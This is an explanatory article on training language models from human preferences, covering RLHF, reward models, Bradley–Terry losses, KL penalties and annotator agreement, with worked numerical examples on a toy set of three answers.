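# Training language models on human preferences: reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation and reranking

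## Preference data and what a model can be trained to do with it

Preference learning is a family of methods for getting a language model to give answers that people like better. The methods use records of human judgements, in which someone reads two or more answers to the same request and marks the best one. Developers use these records after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and becomes fluent but is often unhelpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict the judgements and reward the language model for answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the judgements without this second model. Developers can also use reranking, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws several answers from it and shows the user only the best one.

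### Answers as probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts the next token from the extended text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

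In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain how this term applies to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The prompt x is the situation, the whole answer y is the action, and the language model is the policy, written π(y|x). Training changes the model's parameters, which shifts probability between answers. Because the probabilities always sum to one, an answer can become more likely only if others become less likely.

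Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, although real prompts have too many to list. Before any preference training, the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that we know their true quality, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The model gives the worst answer most often, and its average reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. This starting model, which is kept fixed, is called the reference model, π_ref. Every method of preference learning is a way of getting C to the user more often than π_ref does.

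### Learning by imitation

The most obvious way is to show the model good answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or a stronger model write answers to a set of prompts, and training makes those answers more probable. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples. If the example answer is C, this loss starts at −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and falls to 0.69 when C reaches a probability of 0.5.

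The loss depends only on the probability of C, not on whether the increase came from A or B. If the model now gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the average reward is 1.3. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, the loss is still 0.69, but the average reward is 1.05. An example shows the model one answer to give but doesn't show which of the alternatives are bad.

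Liu and colleagues raise the more practical objections that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, that a fixed set becomes outdated as users' wants change, and that there is rarely one correct response where qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity matter.

SFT is still needed. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than a thousand fine-tuning experiments on models of under 10 billion parameters, dividing a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more data, the best mixtures had a larger share of preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. But leaving out demonstrations altogether hurt results, most of all in mathematics, where the untuned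 model often replied with a single word or phrase and preference training did not teach it to lay out its steps in the required format. Using under a tenth of the examples for SFT first raised results on analytical tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. This is why the reference model in preference learning is usually one that has already been through SFT.

### Why people compare

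Many people who could not write a good poem, or a tactful reply to a grieving friend, can still tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It was meant for tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise as done well, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. They also found that in some domains people found it easier to compare attempts than to give them numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

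Histories of the field usually start with that paper, although earlier work had used human ratings and rankings in simpler settings. For the paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, fitted a reward model to their choices and trained the agent to earn that reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of judgements was enough to teach a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined recordings of human play, available from the start, with comparisons collected during training. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to text in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT combined SFT, a reward model and reinforcement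 learning in the sequence that Liu and colleagues describe as standard, and ChatGPT brought the approach to the general public late that year. Developers have since added rewards from automatic checkers, which can confirm a sum or run a program. Liu and colleagues see these as a complement to human preferences, since automatic checkers cannot determine whether a reply is tactful.

Comparing is easier than writing, but it can be slow. The contractors who watched robot clips needed three to five seconds per judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where annotators read a deliberately difficult query and two long answers, a plain choice between the two took 419 seconds on average. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports ten seconds to five minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents.

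People do not always agree on which response is better. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons about helpfulness and 60% of those about summaries, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. Fifty is a small sample, but the figures fit the 63% agreement that an earlier team reported for a large and widely used set of human judgements. Preference labels are noisy, and a method that treats each one as certain will learn some of the noise.

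Because human labels cost money, many developers now have a language model do the judging. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human preference example costs about $1.30 to commission, while a synthetic one, both written and judged by models, costs one to two cents. A thousand dollars buys 769 human examples or, for the helpfulness task, roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. At equal spending, synthetic data did at least as well on helpfulness at every budget where they trained on both. Human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models tested, but only with a budget of $13,000, and it never did so on summaries. A language model also judged the final results, and it may well favour the same kinds of response as the model that labelled the training data. However, it agreed with the two human readers about as often as they agreed with each other.

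### One preference pair

Liu and colleagues define their notation using an example from the PRISM dataset. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied "As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President of South Africa", then warned that office-holders change and advised the user to check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's reply. A preference pair consists of the prompt x, the chosen answer y_w (w for "winner") and the rejected answer y_l (l for "loser").

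The preference is recorded without a reason. GPT-4's reply is correct, since Ramaphosa had been in office since 2018 and PRISM's organisers gathered the data in late 2023. It is also longer, more polite and more cautious. A model trained on this pair alone could learn to add disclaimers just as easily as it could learn to give accurate answers. Separating these possible reasons for the preference requires many pairs in which accuracy, length and caution vary independently.

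### Other forms of feedback

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate their replies rather than choose between two. Each opening prompt received up to four replies, and the participant placed each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. One reason for this design was that ratings can be converted into rankings but cannot be recovered from them. For example, scores of 90 and 20 yield the same preference pair as scores of 56 and 55. However, ratings are noisier, because rating takes more mental effort than choosing and one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

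An annotator who ranks m answers implicitly judges m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons, though the task gets harder as m grows. A thumbs up or down needs only one answer and a click, which suits a product with many users, but it does not compare the answer with an alternative. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of such signals, also covers separate scores for different qualities, corrected versions of an answer, written comments, and user behaviour from which a developer can infer satisfaction.

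Whether the richer forms of feedback are worth collecting depends on the purpose. The same survey analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset that combines preferences, scores and comments, and finds that the bare preference carries most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregate preference. This test favours the bare preference, since the target is itself a preference. Comments did help to explain how large a score was and why annotators disagreed. Adding detail can also take little extra time once someone has read both answers carefully. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked as well as choose an answer. The full procedure took only 9% longer than the choice alone and produced about ten training pairs per item instead of one.

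### Measuring how far a model has moved

Training on any of these signals changes the model's probabilities, and developers want to limit the change. The reference model holds much that the preference data never mention, such as grammar and general knowledge, and a learned score is least trustworthy on answers unlike those that people judged. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one prompt it is

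KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with the sum running over all answers y. In words, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights.

Suppose training changes the probabilities of answers A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.183, to the distance from the reference. B's probability is unchanged, so it contributes nothing. C contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.458. The total is about 0.275 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and the average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.3. A model that always answered C would have the maximum reward of 2, but its distance from the reference would be ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The last 0.7 of reward therefore requires almost five times as much movement as the first 0.6.

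KL divergence is asymmetric. The divergence of a model that always answers C from the reference model is 1.61 nats, but the divergence of the reference from that model is infinite, because the reference gives probability to answers that the other model rules out. In RLHF, the trained policy comes first in the formula and the reference model second, and a weight β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat.

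### What each method maximises

In a 2024 survey later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Jiang and colleagues sort training methods by objective into four groups: reinforcement learning, contrastive training on better and worse answers, fine-tuning on preferred answers, and fine-tuning on answers labelled by quality. The table combines the last two as imitation and adds reranking, which falls outside the survey's grouping because it involves no training.

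| Family | What it maximises | What it works from | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (RLHF) | The expected reward of the model's own answers, usually minus β times the KL divergence | Prompts and a reward model | Yes |
| Direct methods (DPO and its relatives) | The margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one | Preference pairs | Yes |
| Imitation | The likelihood of selected or labelled answers | Answers that a person or a reward model has picked out or labelled | Yes |
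| Reranking (best-of-n) | The score of the answer returned | Several fresh answers and a reward model | No |

If an annotator compares C with A and chooses C, each method uses that judgement differently. For RLHF, the developer fits a reward model that scores C above A. The reward model also gives B a score, although nobody has judged B, and the developer then trains the policy on the scores its own answers receive. DPO raises the probability of C relative to A, measured against the reference model, and changes B's probability only as a side effect. Imitation either trains on C and discards A, or trains on both with the labels "good" and "bad" and asks for a good answer at the time of use. Reranking leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and with an accurate reward model it returns C whenever C is among the sampled answers.

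In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) instead group methods by the data each update needs (one answer, a pair, a list, or none for methods without training). They object to the usual division between reinforcement learning and supervised methods. They argue that every training method adjusts the log-probabilities of tokens in some set of answers, and that the methods differ in the coefficient that multiplies each adjustment. The coefficient is zero for an answer that imitation discards, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward.

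Gao and colleagues also separate the choice of algorithm from the choice of data. People tend to associate RLHF with on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current version of the model, and DPO with offline data, collected before training. But DPO runs equally well on fresh answers if a person or a model is available to judge them as they appear. A difference in results between RLHF and DPO may therefore come from the data as much as from the objective.

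## Turning comparisons into a reward score

RLHF and best-of-n both need scores for answers that no person has read, and the reward model provides them. It is a language model with a different last layer.

### Building and training the reward model

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a scalar head, which turns the hidden state at the end of an answer into a single number. The simplest head is a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state (4,096 in Mistral 7B). Liu and colleagues note that if the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting the head is a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The input is the difference between the two answers' hidden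 states. Developers often train the whole network instead of only the head.

The scores also need a rule that links them to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the toy example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. C leads B by 1, so C wins with probability σ(1), or 0.731. C leads A by 2 and wins with probability 0.881. The odds of C beating B are 2.72 to 1, and so are the odds of B beating A, so the odds of C beating A must be the product of these, 7.39 to 1. The model therefore predicts how people would choose between C and A even if nobody has compared them. Real people may not be this consistent, but assuming they are allows all three answers to be placed on one scale.

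In training, the reward model scores the two answers of a pair separately, with the same parameters. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.313 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and to 0.127 when it leads by 2, and rises to 1.313 when it trails by 1. The gradient with respect to the gap (the chosen answer's score minus the other's) has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong, including any that an annotator mislabelled.

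Disagreement between annotators gives the scores their scale. If 73 in 100 people prefer C to B, the average loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is about 1. If all 100 prefer C, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or something else limits it.

For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so one answer could appear in as many as eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also meant the model had to process each answer only once. Developers long trained reward models for a single pass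 to avoid overfitting, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes helps.

### Why only differences in reward can be learned

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C therefore fit any set of comparisons exactly as well as scores of 100, 101 and 102. The constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts. In statistical terms, only the differences between scores for the same prompt are identifiable.

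The offset for each prompt does no harm when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It doesn't change the optimum in reinforcement learning either, because it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. But a score of 5 for an answer about tax and 3 for a sonnet does not mean that the tax answer is better. A developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score, or compares average scores across topics, is relying on offsets that the comparisons don't determine. The offsets are unlikely to differ wildly, because one network scores every prompt, but the loss doesn't correct them.

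InstructGPT's developers shifted the reward model's scores so that the answers written by their labellers averaged zero. This changes every score by the same constant, so the offsets between prompts remain. Subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt removes those offsets, but the result shows only how an answer compares with the others.

### How often people agree, and how accurate reward models are

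InstructGPT's reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other. It predicted the choices of labellers whose data it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group did so on 77.3%.

More recent agreement figures are similar, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same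 response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small, and participants could also answer "about the same".

Much of the disagreement is about whether one answer is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators judged 120 pairs and could declare a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. A dataset that forces a choice turns such near-ties into labels that look as definite as any other. In other cases, groups of raters want different things, which is a problem for the objective itself. The next section discusses this problem.

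A model trained on the labels can sometimes exceed the 71.4% agreement rate that Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for any such model. Suppose that 83% of people prefer one answer in each pair and 17% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random then agree 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of the time, but a model that always predicts the popular answer matches 83% of the labels. The upper limit equals the agreement rate only if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the rest.

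Collecting several labels per pair removes some of the noise. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Discarding doubtful labels did not help, since low-confidence labels and those from labellers who agreed less with others still improved the reward model.

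Accuracy on human choices is hard to interpret when the choices are this noisy, so Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly around answers that are right or wrong. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must find the one good answer among four, and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers used programs, majority votes, AI judges and manual checks to decide which answers were good. Five parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good reward model should score all the correct ones about equally. The best model the researchers list, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without a particular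 letter.

Progress on such tests has been fast. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results on RM-Bench. The hard part of that test pairs a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more polished style. An earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3% on that part, no better than chance. A later version with the same base model, trained with a set of 40 million preference pairs, scored 93.5%.

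Accuracy in predicting human preferences has not risen in the same way. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of reward models and AI judges on a large set of human preferences. The best result is 70.6%, close to InstructGPT's figure from four years earlier, though on different data. Disagreement among the labellers is the likely reason, since the same model scores 82.6% on RM-Bench.

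### Why accuracy does not settle usefulness

Developers want to know whether a reward model will produce a better language model, but its benchmark score may not predict this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench were correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on their newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, with their performance in both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests and used each of 113 reward models to select one. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

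The link between benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results was much weaker. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used). The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, so above a modest score, extra accuracy helped little. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse and often failed to improve the policy. They were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise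 developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to answers sampled from the policy. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the scores provide almost no training signal.

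The toy policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reward variance is 0.61. One faulty reward model gives scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which rank every pair correctly but have a variance of only 0.00006. A second gives 1, 0 and 2, so it wrongly ranks A above B, but its variance is 0.49. If training adjusts the three probabilities directly, one small step with the second model raises the true average reward nearly eight times as much as the same step with the first.

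In this case the developer could multiply the first model's scores by 100. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model uses most of its range on answers that the policy almost never gives, for example by separating gibberish sharply from everything else. Reward variance also depends on the policy. With the true rewards, a policy that gave A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each would have a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.61. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that different starting policies can need different reward models. This may partly explain why mixing model families failed for Malik and colleagues, although nobody has shown that it does.

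To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the gold reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several other reward models, after putting all the models' scores on a common scale. One model ranked answers perfectly but had artificially low reward variance, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from outside the policy. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificially low-variance model. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

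A reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model improved the policy faster than training on the gold reward, but with longer training the gain levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training on it raised its own score the most but did not produce the best gold reward.

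### How the choice of pairs shapes the score

The scores also depend on which answers end up in a pair. A common way to build pairs is to sample N answers, mark the best one as chosen, and take the rejected answer from the rest, either at random or by picking the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such data. They get an exact answer for a simplified case, in which the labeller always identifies the best of the N and the rejected answer is a separate random sample. The learned reward is then

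log [P_best(y|x) / P_base(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt,

where P_base is the probability of sampling the answer and P_best is the probability that it turns out to be the best of N. The ranking comes out right, but the distances do not come from the true rewards. For N = 2 in the toy example, the probabilities of being the best are 0.25 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.36 for C. The learned gap between B and A is 0.96 and the gap between C and B is 0.33, although both true gaps are 1. For N = 4 the gaps become 2.23 and 0.94. They would be the same if C's true reward were 50, because the labels record only which answer was best.

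The rejected answer normally comes from the same batch. No exact formula exists for this case, but the learned rewards approach those of the simplified case as N grows. A larger N widens the gaps between rewards, which makes each ordering easier to learn from few pairs. But nearly every pair then contains one of the best answers, so the training data includes few comparisons between middling ones.

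The best choice of N depends on whether labels or generated answers are scarcer. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, using a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated answers. A reward model did the labelling in this experiment. A person would have to read all 16 answers to find the best one, so human effort would not fall as much as the number of pairs. On artificial data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, but the researchers saw no such reversal on real prompts.

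The quality of the sampled answers also matters. For a safety dataset, accuracy rose when Pukdee and colleagues added more low-scoring answers and fell when they added more high-scoring ones. They argue that the gap between two answers grows with the share of sampled answers that fall between them in quality, so flawed but tolerable answers help separate harmful ones from acceptable ones.

### Judges that write before they score

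Developers can also keep the language model's ability to generate text and use it as a generative judge. Given the prompt and candidate answers, the judge writes out its reasoning, then picks a winner or gives a rating. This takes more compute than producing a scalar score because the judge must generate a passage of text each time.

Malik and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5% on RewardBench 2, below the much smaller Skywork model's 84.1%. Gemini did better in mathematics, where working through the problem helps, scoring 89.8% to Skywork's 77.6%. Training a model specifically to reason about verdicts does not guarantee a good judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 43% to 60% for four such models and 57.0% for Qwen3-8B, a general model without that training.

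Better instructions made a larger difference. Yue and colleagues had a model write a reusable guide for each subject, with a procedure for comparing answers and a set of principles. They generated several versions and kept the one that did best on about 100 labelled cases. With these guides, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 68.3% to 86.8% on RewardBench 2 without any change to its parameters. These averages exclude questions with several correct answers. On the same questions, the Skywork model averages 84.7%. The gain was especially large in safety, from 68.0% to 96.4%, so some of it probably comes from learning the benchmark's own rules on when a model should refuse.

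Generative judges vary widely in how much they rely on human judgement. If the developer trains the judge on preference pairs, it learns to match people's choices, as a scalar reward model does. The standards of a judge that is only prompted come from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. In the method of Yue and colleagues, a model writes the guides, and labelled cases are used to choose which one to keep.

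### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, often with weights. A judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted average is the reward. Having people write a rubric for every prompt is expensive, so developers often have a model do it.

Such rubrics can make a judge worse. When Qwen3-8B wrote a rubric for each prompt and then followed it, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. Yue and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the model writing the rubric without access to the answers. The rubric can then omit the point on which the answers differ, or include a requirement that doesn't matter.

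Lv and colleagues used human comparisons of reports to train the model that writes the rubric. For each prompt, the model receives a reward of +1 if its rubric ranks the experts' preferred report above the other, and −1 otherwise. They tested the trained model on pairs held back from training.

| What decides between two reports | Agreement with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
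| GPT-5 choosing directly | 59.9% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on an AI judge's opinion of the rubric | 61.5% |
| The same model, trained on the experts' choices | 64.8% |
| The same model, trained on both | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance, even though people wrote it. Replacing the AI judge's opinion with the experts' choices added 3.3 points, which directly measures what the human comparisons contributed. The trained rubrics also worked better as a reward. A research system that Lv and colleagues trained with them scored 49.3 on a public benchmark for research reports, against 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 41.8 without this training. Language models score that benchmark, so the result does not show that people would see the same improvement. The experts' judgement affects the score for a new prompt only indirectly, because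 one model writes the criteria and another applies them.

### Labels from an AI

A language model can also replace the annotators without changing the rest of the method. It picks the better answer in each pair, and the developer trains an ordinary scalar reward model on its choices. This is far cheaper than paying people, as Banerjee and colleagues' prices show.

People usually defend AI labels by arguing that they match human labels about as well as people match each other. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reported this for GPT-4, using a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People scored 0.170 with each other and 0.219 with GPT-4, so GPT-4 did better than the human benchmark, but that benchmark was very low. *TaP* (2025) reported higher agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. People agreed with each other nearly 80%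 of the time and with the AI labellers about 80% to 90% of the time, while the AI labellers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

That last figure shows that AI labels are consistent, which makes them easy for a reward model to learn. They can still be wrong, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers. Human judgement enters only through the labelling model's training and the instructions people write for it. A human check on a few hundred pairs can reveal a poor labeller, but it adds no human choices to the reward model's training data.

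## What is maximised and how far the model may drift

If a developer trained the policy only to earn the highest average score, the best policy would give the top-scoring answer every time, even where the reward model is mistaken. RLHF therefore maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The answers y come from the policy itself, and both terms are averages over the training prompts.

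With β = 1, each nat of movement subtracts one unit of reward. The untrained toy model has not moved, so it has no penalty and scores 0.70. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, so it scores 0.39, which is worse than the untrained model. The policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) scores 1.30 − 0.275 = 1.025, which is very close to the best possible score.

### Deriving the best policy

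The best policy has an exact formula. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of the proof. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Writing out the KL divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The reward r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide each term by it. The result is a proper probability distribution,

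π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and substituting it into the previous line gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only policy that maximises J.

For the toy example with β = 1, the three terms are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.718 and 0.2 × 7.389. They sum to 2.793, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, at a distance of 0.32 nats. B becomes slightly less likely even though its reward of 1 is above the old average, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β ln Z, which here is 1.03.

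| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that penalising divergence from the reference is equivalent to setting a hard limit on it. Each row therefore also gives the policy with the highest expected reward under some limit. For example, no policy within 0.32 nats of the reference has a higher expected reward than the policy in the β = 1 row.

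A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling both β and every reward leaves π* unchanged. The formula assumes that the policy can take any distribution for each prompt, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts and can only approximate π*. Developers also cannot compute Z for a real prompt, because the sum runs over every possible answer, so they have to approach π* by training or by sampling.

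### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence for each answer, and π* is the posterior. Before training, the odds of C against A are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. The evidence multiplies these odds by e², or 7.39, to give 2.96. With β = 2, the factor would be 2.72. A stronger penalty makes the update smaller, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also explains.

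On this reading, choosing the target distribution is a separate problem from reaching it. RLHF trains a network to approximate the posterior, while methods that filter or reweight a fixed model's answers are meant to sample from it. A failure can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one. The target need not come from a reward score. If the only requirement is that the model never gives answer A, the natural target gives A zero probability and keeps the ratio of B to C unchanged, which results in (0, 0.6, 0.4).

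Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. Without the penalty, it makes models repetitive and less fluent, as researchers had seen in translation, summarisation and dialogue. A method that minimises a different divergence from a target distribution, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, had produced results comparable to those of RLHF. They conclude that the divergence explains RLHF's success. Their argument is persuasive about the penalty, although the reward still determines the target distribution.

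They also list what their account leaves unexplained, including the observation from RLHF experiments that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. For small movements, the closed form also gives a square-root relation, in which the gain in reward is about √(2 × reward variance × KL). In the toy example with β = 2, this predicts a gain of 0.32, and the true gain is 0.33. But this relation compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas the experiments followed single policies through training.

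### Minority answers as β shrinks

As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, however narrow the lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. A perfect Bradley–Terry reward model gives the more popular answer a reward 0.04 higher. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the policy produces the more popular one 51% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.01.

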